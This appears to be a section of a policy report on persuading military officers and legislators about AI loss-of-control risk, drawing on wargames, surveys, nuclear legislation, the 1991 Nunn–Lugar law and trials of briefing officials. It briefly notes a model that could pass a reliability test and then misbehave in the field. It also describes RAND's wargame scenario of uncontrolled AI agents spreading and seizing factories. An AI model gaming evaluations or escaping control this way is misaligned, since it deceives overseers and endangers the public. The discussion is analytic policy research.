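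People who want officers to take AI risk seriously usually restate it as a problem officers already study. Samotin (2026), for example, tested for automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation too readily, in a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and a demographically similar comparison group. *Trust but Verify*, Perry's paper from the US Air Force's fellowship programme, judges language models by their character, competence and control, much as a commander might judge a subordinate. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) asks the army to consider how well people and machines make decisions together, as well as how reliable the model is.

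Officers listen to this language, but it leaves out much of what worries people about superintelligence. A system that could recognise a reliability test might pass it and then misbehave in the field, and its good score would make officers trust it more. An officer who hears that AI is unreliable may also conclude that the army needs better AI, and ask for money to build it. Commanders who refuse to use a model still cannot stop a company from training one.

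Advocates can raise existential risk in a document about national security. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists an "existential threat due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence" alongside cyberattacks and global tyranny. It also lists military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly, so an officer could read the list as a reason to adopt AI faster.

### Classrooms and unofficial talks

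War colleges teach officers who have had long careers, some of whom will become generals and admirals. West Point teaches people at the start of their careers, and it made AI a special academic focus for 2024–25 after models like ChatGPT arrived (Defense One, 2026). Since 1958, the Air Force has sent a few experienced officers to civilian institutions for a year at a time.

Some of this teaching covers topics close to loss of control. In the US military podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss "minotaurs", teams of human soldiers under the command of an AI. They contrast these with the "centaurs" that military planners prefer, in which the human is in charge. Officers hear such arguments from their own institutions, so listening does not associate them with a campaign. They also attend classes as part of the job, whereas the legislators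 who met ControlAI chose to meet it. An outside advocate can reach officers this way only if the college invites one.

Experts from rival states also meet unofficially. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, with former officials and retired officers among the participants. People who no longer hold office can try out an idea without committing their governments, then take it to former colleagues still in office. This makes the talks useful, but it also makes their influence very hard to trace, because a minister who adopts the idea has no reason to say where it came from.

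### A robot insurgency in two hours

Armed forces have long used wargames for training, so officers need little persuading to play one about AI. The research organisation RAND has built a series of exercises on AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025.

Ten to 16 players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned departments but need not imitate the people who run them. They do no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours.

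In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits drones, driverless vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Players question an expert, discuss their options and advise the president. The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no person controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

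Players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so players asked for a way to identify the source of an AI attack quickly and looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres.

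In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Players in every run said they would need to cooperate with China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis.

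That is a notable request from people playing America's security chiefs, but the scenario did much to prompt it. RAND built the exercise around loss of control and told the players in the second turn that it had happened. A player can give good advice about a rogue AI and still believe afterwards that there will never be one.

Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the final run, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The serving officials were mostly civil servants, with several from the military. At the end, the facilitator asked players to reconsider their first decisions. RAND planned to run the scenario again with better options for the players, and to compare the results with those of other scenarios. It was studying what a government would need in such a crisis and did not examine whether the players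 worked any differently afterwards.

RAND has now run enough exercises to find out whether officials change anything afterwards. By October 2025 it had run them 52 times with nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. At two hours a session, that is about 700 places for players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten more sessions, with 119 participants, about AI and a man-made virus. RAND has also run exercises in Europe with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. If RAND kept its attendance lists, it could ask the officials on them what they have changed since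 taking part.

### Who plays Intelligence Rising

An older game, Intelligence Rising, is explicitly intended to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Its designers had run 30 sessions of an early version by the time they published *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). In the later version, two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play AI companies. Each turn, a team picks two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue. It may keep either choice secret. The teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and the facilitator then decides what happens.

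*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games. Companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. These patterns partly reflect the views of the facilitators, who designed the game and judged the results of the players' actions.

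Few of the players seem to have been officials. Of the 43 games, five took place at effective altruism conferences, and most of the others were for universities, students, training courses, think tanks and companies. The published breakdown has no category for governments or armed forces. In at least 25 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

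In 2024 an evaluation of the game's effect on players was still forthcoming, but the facilitators recorded that they themselves had become more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" it if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

### What officers say they trust

Lushenko has some of the best evidence on what serving officers think. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. According to an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the sample included nearly 100 officers and does not represent the US military as a whole.

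Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system that the army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. The details varied at random, including the system's accuracy, its independence from human control, the number of civilians killed and the countries that also had it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

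| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence gathering instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Highest accuracy instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| A different country also has the system | No clear effect |

Officers evidently do not need an outsider to tell them that people should stay in control. More surprisingly, they trusted a system more when international rules governed it, and American rules raised trust almost as much. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made little difference to officers' trust, although Lushenko had expected competition to increase it.

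Advocates should still be careful with these results. Lushenko applies them to decisions in the "war room", but the officers rated army technology in a battlefield scenario, and none of the descriptions involved an AI that resists its operators. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) also warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust. For example, a colonel could recommend a weapon despite distrusting it because China has one.

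In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had people make decisions instead of rating their trust. They divided 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government and academia into 48 teams. Each team advised the president during a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The researchers told some teams that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how well its crew had trained. Later, every team learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Some teams also learned that China was escalating, and the rest that it was trying to keep the status quo.

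China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Accuracy had clearly mattered to Lushenko's officers. With 48 teams divided among four combinations, or about 12 in each, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. But if the difference between the two studies is real, an advocate who convinces officers that a system is unreliable may lower their opinion of it without changing what they recommend in a crisis.

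The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. GPT-4 chose ten of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, and GPT-4o matched them on nine. Both chose to let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the humans did. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are now old, so their choices are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment is still a good way to show an officer the problem, because it presents AI as a staff whose advice differs subtly from that of the staff he knows.

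### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear powers have gone further to limit AI's role in nuclear weapons than in any other military use. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review used nearly the same words that year. In July 2024 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, tried to write this into law with an amendment to the annual defence bill requiring a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing the president's decisions (Congressional Record, 2024).

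In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress enacted section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025, which protects "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the section to Biden and Xi's shared position.

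The enacted wording dropped the word "informing". The information a president receives includes satellite data and software that warn of incoming missiles. A person must still carry out the order to launch, but AI may help produce the warning that prompts it. Automation bias would be most dangerous here, because the president would have only minutes to question a false alarm.

Encode, one of the groups that briefed the attorneys general about OpenAI, claims partial credit for the section. It says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it worked with the armed services committees of both chambers and led a coalition that included former defence officials and AI safety researchers. It describes the use of AI in early warning as something the policy allows, not as a defeat.

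The claim is believable, but the Pentagon had already adopted a broader version of the policy, so Encode only had to persuade Congress to write into law part of what the military said it was already doing. That has some value, because a new administration can rewrite a posture review by itself but needs Congress to repeal a law. However, the section is only weakly binding. Its heading, given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, labels it a "sense of Congress", the usual term for an opinion.

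In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger text in its draft of the act for 2027. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Markey, Ted Lieu and two other members had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed eight days earlier.

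The draft also covers autonomous weapons, a subject on which American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down, and the military would keep records of failures and near misses. Many AI safety advocates would recognise these practical safeguards. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office responsible for realistic testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

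Most of this language came from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's armed services committee and defence spending panel. The Republican majority accepted it weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot explain why they did so. Congress had not passed the final act by early December.

### Ordering generals to think about AGI

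Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so advocates try to attach AI provisions to it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen in the act for 2026, many meant to speed up the military's use of AI. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says it helped this section survive negotiations between the House and Senate.

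The more unusual Section 1535 orders the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass". They must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading, what progress adversaries are making, and how to reduce the risks. The law sets deadlines of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee and 31 January 2027 for a report to Congress, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*.

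Congress can order a group of senior officers to meet every quarter to discuss AGI, which no outsider could make them do. The order reaches them through the chain of command. On the ladder of outcomes it is an official act, and it requires people with power over weapons and budgets to consider the subject.

The idea appeared in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July. His bill called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The new name is vaguer. The enacted section still mentions AGI but, as Lawfare points out, does not define it. The committee must also plan for adopting advanced AI. Its members could fulfil every duty in the law by recommending that the United States build AGI before China does.

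It is unclear who gave Rounds the idea. Mark Beall's group had been lobbying Congress for more than a year, and Beall had testified about AGI in the House five weeks earlier. But Rounds had helped Chuck Schumer run the Senate's closed meetings on AI in 2023, which may have prepared him to write this section.

### The Pentagon in September 2026

Laws about AGI have not made the Pentagon's leaders fear it. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a defence industry conference two days after Jacob Coxon's warning that predictions of human extinction amounted to fear of data centres and of change, presented in well-crafted tweets. He cautioned against a recurring "doom loop" and said that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government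 could deal with the risks.

Michael had reasons to distrust Coxon. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, a supply chain risk, and the company had sued. Michael said his department had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. He might have listened more patiently to the same warning from a retired general. But people who worry about loss of control consider competition between companies one of its causes, so he disagreed with them on substance as well as tone.

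His remarks are strong evidence that years of exercises and legislation have not changed the Pentagon's priorities. The steering committee answers to Pete Hegseth, who in February accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism while trying to strong-arm the military. The committee's report will be better evidence than any speech. If the committee treats loss of control as a danger in its own right and asks for money or authority to prevent it, some of the department's senior people have taken the problem seriously despite their superiors. The military version of the argument has replaced the original if the report covers only reliability and China.

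Michael is a political appointee, and serving officers who disagree with him are unlikely to say so in public. So anonymous surveys like Lushenko's are a better guide to their views than their silence. War colleges could also test whether an exercise changes those views. Because they teach officers in small seminars, a college could randomly choose which seminars play Robot Insurgency this year and which play it next year. After the first group plays and before the second does, the college could ask both groups what tests they would demand before letting an AI agent operate on a military network.

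## The briefings behind the Nunn–Lugar nuclear security law of 1991

At the end of 1991, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million helping the Soviet Union guard and dismantle nuclear weapons. The sponsors were Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Six days before the Senate voted, a group of outside experts briefed them both. Many of the participants later wrote accounts of what happened, so readers can follow the path from engagement to law almost day by day.

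The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons. Most were in Russia, but there were also large arsenals in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which were about to become independent. Thieves could steal a weapon, unpaid officers could sell one, and thousands of weapons scientists did not know where their next pay would come from. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had promised to destroy many of the smaller weapons and asked the West for help. Without that help, the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 a year and would need seven years for the 15,000 he had promised to destroy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'*.

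### Years of seminars

Dick Clark, a former senator with a doctorate in Russian history, had been stunned by how little many of his colleagues knew about the Soviet Union. He founded the Aspen Institute's Congressional Program in 1983, and two years later began a series of conferences and breakfasts on US–Soviet relations. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Aspen Institute Congressional Program* (2007) describes the conferences. They lasted four days, and members of Congress could not skip a session. Nobody could speak for more than three minutes at a time. Clark invited both parties, both chambers and members' spouses, whose presence discouraged aggressive debate. Scholars stayed available to talk in their free time.

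David Obey, a Democratic congressman, first thought the idea "hare-brained", but came to prefer the conferences to hearings, where he had five minutes to ask questions. According to Dent (2023), who now runs the programme, it endorsed no legislation and Clark wanted experts with various perspectives. Its guests could therefore hear specialists disagree. British parliamentarians usually could not do this in their 45-minute meetings with ControlAI.

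The Carnegie Corporation, a large foundation, paid for the first conferences. Its president, David Hamburg, had launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2012). The programme funded research on arms control and meetings between Soviet and American scholars. The MacArthur Foundation began supporting Clark's seminars in 1987. By the 1991 crisis, some of the senators, scholars and Soviet analysts involved had known each other for years.

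### The coup and the first proposal

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in a coup that collapsed within days. Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen conference in Budapest. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet defence analyst Nunn knew from earlier meetings between legislators, flew home from the conference and phoned Nunn, urging him to follow. The Soviet ambassador delivered a visa in half an hour.

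In Moscow, Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity. "He did not answer the question," Nunn told Budjeryn in an interview (*Sen. Sam Nunn*, 2017). Nunn and his staff began working out a bill on the plane home.

Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, wanted to send the Soviets humanitarian aid. He and Nunn combined their ideas into a $1 billion plan and added it to the annual defence bill while the House and Senate were reconciling their versions, although neither chamber had voted on the plan. The American economy was weak, the White House offered little support, and opponents objected to helping an enemy with money that poor Americans needed. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on 13 November.

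### Twelve days in November

Meanwhile, a Harvard team under Ashton Carter had spent six months studying what might happen to the arsenal if the Soviet state broke up. Carnegie paid for the study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution to meet Nunn and Lugar. The senators' aides were already working on a similar plan. After presenting the findings, Carter stayed behind and drafted the bill with three of the aides. This account comes from a memoir by Carter and Perry, excerpted in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), an Open Philanthropy study of what foundations contributed to the law.

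Two days later, Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators to breakfast, and Carter repeated his briefing. Some senators bargained over other matters in return for their support, and Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

The Senate approved the measure by 86 to 8 on 25 November, according to the U.S. Senate's list of votes. Congress then lowered the limit from $500 million to $400 million. President George H. W. Bush signed the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

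| | Nunn and Aspin's plan | Nunn and Lugar's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democratic committee chairmen | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Limit | $1 billion | $500 million, later $400 million |
| Securing and destroying weapons | Included | Included |
| Food and medicine | Included | Left to a separate amendment |
| Retraining and housing for Soviet officers | Included | Dropped |
| Result | Withdrawn on 13 November | Passed the Senate on 25 November |

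### The senators' own reasons

The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) records what senators said before they voted. Robert Byrd of West Virginia had opposed foreign aid for years and expected to oppose it again, but he supported this measure because it would make the United States safer and might eventually free defence money for spending at home. John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, thought it would protect against an accidental launch better and more cheaply than missile defence. Nunn, by contrast, likened the measure to missile defence when he appealed to Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, with whom he had worked on the issue. He called it "SDI up close", a reference to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme.

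Wallop still voted no. He argued that if Americans paid to destroy old Soviet weapons, the Soviets would have more to spend on new ones, and that intelligence showed they were still modernising their arsenal. Joe Biden replied that anyone would help a criminal unload a gun pointed at their own head, even if the criminal might come back with another.

Carter brought these senators an analysis and helped write the legislation. They found their own reasons to vote for it and did not have to adopt his outlook or join his circle. If they had stopped attending Aspen's seminars, they would have lost some foreign trips and interesting conversations, but not their jobs, friends or beliefs.

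Clark's seminars included members of Congress from both parties, and he did not tell them how to vote. Outsiders could still be suspicious, because foundations paid the travel costs of members and their spouses, and the Aspen Institute's *United States-Soviet relations* (1987), the record of one conference, is subtitled "building a congressional cadre". After leaving the Senate, Nunn co-founded a non-profit against nuclear dangers, which Carnegie later supported. But the seminars seem unlikely to have recruited him, because he had been worried about these dangers since the 1970s, when a guard at an American nuclear base in Germany invited him to the barracks to hear about the drugs, drinking and poor security there.

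### Epistemic communities and policy windows

Political scientists call a group like the one around Carter and Hamburg an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem shapes policy. Emanuel Adler used the term in a 1992 study of how nuclear arms control began. He described American scientists and strategists who, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, came to believe that rival powers could cooperate to make nuclear war less likely while remaining rivals. Some of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration. Their belief also spread to Soviet experts, and Adler argued that it helped to produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

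Sara Kutchesfahani applied the concept to the 1991 law in a doctoral thesis that Soskis summarises. She counts Soviet experts such as Kokoshin as members of the community. In her account, the experts developed the idea, Hamburg connected them to the senators, and the senators took it to Congress. The four people who drafted the bill already agreed about the danger and roughly what to do, which helps explain why they could write it so quickly. The concept's weakness is that a historian who knows the outcome can define the community as whoever turned out to matter.

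John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more useful for explaining the timing. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or the politics makes officials receptive. The window soon closes, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

The coup drew attention to the problem in August, and Nunn had a proposal by the autumn, but aid to Moscow was still politically difficult. Democrats had been attacking Bush for caring more about foreigners than Americans, so he had little reason to support it. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, asked for a truce and for Congress to share responsibility. The parties stopped fighting over the subject just before Congress went home for the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*.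 If the experts had waited until after the coup to look for senators to brief, they might well have missed this chance.

### How much the briefing changed

Soskis points out that the failed plan allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Congress rejected aid to secure Soviet weapons, Carter then gave his briefings, and within two weeks several opponents had changed their minds. Nunn said in a 1995 speech that the Harvard report had "an astounding effect".

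But Carter's briefing was only one of several changes between the two attempts. The new plan had a prominent Republican sponsor, cost half as much and carried strict conditions. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, told the Senate that narrowing the plan had made it workable. Soviet officials had also come to Washington to ask for help. Ted Stevens of Alaska said one delegation made "a very, very compelling case", and an American expert told Kutchesfahani, "None of this would have happened without Russian involvement."

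Opinion seems to have shifted more broadly than Carter's briefing could explain. The same day, the Senate also approved $200 million for a military airlift of food and medicine, by a similarly large majority. The airlift was the part of the original plan that most resembled foreign aid, and the Harvard study was not about it. Fear about the weapons may still have helped it pass, since its sponsor, David Boren, warned that hunger could bring down the government that controlled them.

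The text of the law provides better evidence of Carter's influence. Nunn told the Senate that the Harvard team had identified three dangers: that the weapons would end up under unstable new governments, that someone would steal, sell or use them, and that they would spread abroad. The amendment's findings list the same three dangers in the same order and in much the same words. Most of the practical provisions, on transporting, storing and destroying weapons, were already in Nunn and Aspin's plan, so the study seems to have influenced the argument for the law more than its provisions.

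People also disagree about who had the idea first, despite dated records and willing witnesses. The Commonwealth Club credits scholars at Harvard and Stanford, while Nunn remembers working it out on the plane from Moscow. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that his interest began in 1986, when he and Nunn went to Geneva for arms talks.

Participants' memories are also sometimes wrong. Nunn mistakenly said in 1995 that he and Aspin had withdrawn their plan in late September, and Carter and Perry dated the Senate vote to 28 November, three days after it took place. These mistakes are small, but they are a reason to be cautious when a participant recalls which meeting changed everyone's mind.

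Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress would not have returned to the subject until the new year, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed. The administration was slow to use the money, which reduced the practical benefit of passing the law sooner. According to GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, most of the $400 million still had no specific project in July 1992. Nunn replied to criticism of the delay that even unspent money had made the Russians take the problem more seriously.

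The programme accomplished much more later. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their nuclear weapons, and Lugar counted 7,514 warheads dismantled or eliminated under the programme by the end of 2009. Moscow would have destroyed some of these anyway, though more slowly. Perry and Carter deserve part of the credit for what happened after 1991, because both went to work at the Pentagon, Perry as defence secretary and Carter as the official responsible for the programme. By then they were influencing it as officeholders rather than as outside briefers.

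People also remember this case because it succeeded. Much of the story comes from Carnegie, which paid for the study, and from participants who are proud of the law. In its account of the Aspen seminars, Carnegie traces a few laws to them but does not say how many seminars led to nothing. The Russia series alone was about to hold its 24th session in 2007. A researcher could list every study and seminar on nuclear policy that Carnegie and MacArthur funded in the 1980s and check which of their proposals governments adopted. Without such a list, a funder of AI briefings cannot know how often to expect a result like this one.

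### What carries over to AI

Advocates can copy the preparation behind the law. Hamburg knew both the experts and the senators before he needed to introduce them. Carter had a finished study that he could turn into a bill with the senators' aides. When Orpheus arrived in Washington in 2023 without draft legislation, staffers asked for some. Nunn and Lugar also gave up parts of their plan that other senators disliked. Congress restored some of these the following year, including housing for Soviet officers.

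Nobody in the Senate doubted that Soviet warheads existed or could destroy American cities, whereas experts still dispute whether people will lose control of AI. An inspector can also watch a technician take a warhead apart, but the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute say no known method ensures that a model does what its developers intend.

The politics were also easier in 1991 than they are for AI. Moscow was asking for help with disarming, whereas no major AI power is asking others to help dismantle its models. The money was about one-sixth of one per cent of the defence budget, and some of it could go to American contractors. A strict limit on AI would cost some of the country's largest companies a great deal. Nunn chaired the committee that wrote the defence bill, while many of the members most worried about AI have no such position. Congress's alarm in September 2026 also created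 an opportunity, but its members wanted very different things.

An AI measure modelled on the 1991 law would therefore be much smaller than a ban on superintelligence. It might pay for a private channel to Beijing for use in AI emergencies, which the players in RAND's exercises repeatedly wanted. China would have its own reasons to accept, and no American company would lose business. A senator could vote for it without believing that AI will cause extinction.

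## Randomized trials of briefing and training officials

We can't know how the Senate would have voted in November 1991 without Ashton Carter's briefing. But a researcher with many officials to study can randomly choose who gets a briefing, which splits those who would have acted anyway about evenly between the two groups. If the briefed group then acts more often, by a margin too large to be chance, the briefing caused the difference.

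Economists, political scientists and public health researchers have run randomized trials of briefing and training mayors, legislators and civil servants on topics such as tax letters, child welfare, veterans' benefits and Covid. No published trial seems to have tested whether a briefing on severe risks from AI changes what officials do, so advocates have to reason from trials about policies that are much easier to adopt.

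### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

In late 2016 Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities held a convention in Brasília for mayors about to start their terms. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors due to attend and invited them to a session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. The session lasted 45 minutes, the same as ControlAI's briefings in Britain. A Brazilian instructor described the letters, showed an example and explained what trials elsewhere had found, such as a 10 per cent increase in tax compliance from simple reminders in Peru. She then took questions, and the mayors left with a printed summary.

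Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, and younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend. To avoid bias from this self-selection, Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then divided the difference by the share of invited mayors who attended. If an invitation raises the use of letters by about 4 percentage points, then attending raises it by about 10 points (4 ÷ 0.38). This assumes that the invitation did not affect mayors who stayed away, although a few of them may have read the summary, which the researchers also emailed.

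Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of the municipalities. Without the session, about 32 per cent of towns sent reminders. Attending raised this share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Mayors and tax officials gave similar answers when interviewed separately, so the mayors were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

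More than a year after the session, mayors who attended gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work, and so did their tax staff, who had not been invited. This is the best evidence that one short meeting can change officials' beliefs for longer than a few weeks, and that the new beliefs can spread through an office. Segerie reports that Roman Yampolskiy's talk left policymakers "shaken", but the report includes no such follow-up.

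It is less clear that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Some may not have thought of sending letters, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The researchers had also chosen a policy that was cheap, easy and politically harmless.

A separate experiment measured how much officials want evidence. Each of 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, received 100 tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. They could spend tickets to learn what a study of an early childhood programme had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about US$36, and 98 per cent offered at least one, according to J-PAL's *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil*. They offered more for large studies than for small ones. After learning a result, most officials moved their own estimates towards it, but about a quarter did not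 change theirs.

These officials had come to meetings about running a municipality, not about research, so their interest supports Segerie's view that many policymakers would listen to evidence if somebody brought it to them. But officials might pay much less for an answer that requires an international treaty than for one they can use at home.

### Research language in Congress

The only one of these trials to involve the US Congress tested a service that matches congressional offices with academics. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues worked with 96 offices in the 2019–2020 Congress on policies for children and families. A member of the team first asked each office's staff what they were working on and what they needed to know. The team then found researchers with the right expertise, trained them and brought them to meet the staff. Offices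 in the comparison group got publicly available research instead.

Over the next six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which used the language of research. The share of offices introducing at least one bill that used this language was 23.3 per cent higher in the matched group. Matched offices were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, so the service changed what the bills contained. Staff in the matched group also rated research 7 per cent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for designing policies or winning arguments about them.

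Few other trials measure anything as close to lawmaking as the formal step of introducing a bill. The measure is still loose, because a bill could count if it cited a good experiment or if it asked an agency for a study. Crowley and colleagues did not examine whether the bills were any better or whether Congress passed them. The people who developed the service also ran the trial, so the result would be more convincing if others replicated it.

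The method closely resembles CeSIA's "useful assistant" approach. The team began with the office's own work, offered help and hoped that staffers would call again with other questions. The trial therefore gives some support to Segerie's approach, at least where an office wants help with a subject it already handles. It doesn't show that the help eventually leads officials to a subject they hadn't asked about, which is why people worried about AI would use the approach.

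Crowley and colleagues also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either this programme or ordinary training in dealing with policymakers. Researchers who got the ordinary training dealt with policymakers less over time and came to see less value for their own work in doing so. Those in the programme showed no significant drop. This could matter for AI safety, which has few advocates, because an organisation that introduces researchers to officials and helps them prepare may keep people in the work who would otherwise give it up.

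### Two experiments by email

Meetings take time, so researchers have also tested whether emails alone can affect legislators. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) describe a trial with American state legislators who sat on health committees during the Covid pandemic. Over 13 months they sent 3,034 legislators and their staff up to 75 emails with short summaries of research, each from a researcher who would answer replies. They sent none to a comparison group of 1,016 legislators, which they kept small to withhold information from as few people as possible during an emergency.

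The legislators who got the emails wrote 24 per cent more social media posts about Covid that used research language, with a margin of error from 4 to 48 per cent. That was about 789 extra posts from some 3,000 legislators, or roughly one for every four people. About 70 per cent of all legislators in the study wrote no such post. Scott and colleagues searched for phrases and did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that said "data shows" and then got the data wrong would still have counted.

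Legislators who received a weekly summary also posted much less about the need for new research. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 31 per cent, but the ratio was 0.31, which means a fall of 69 per cent. Perhaps these legislators felt that enough research existed. An organisation that wants governments to pay for AI safety research could therefore make officials less interested in funding it by briefing them on what is already known.

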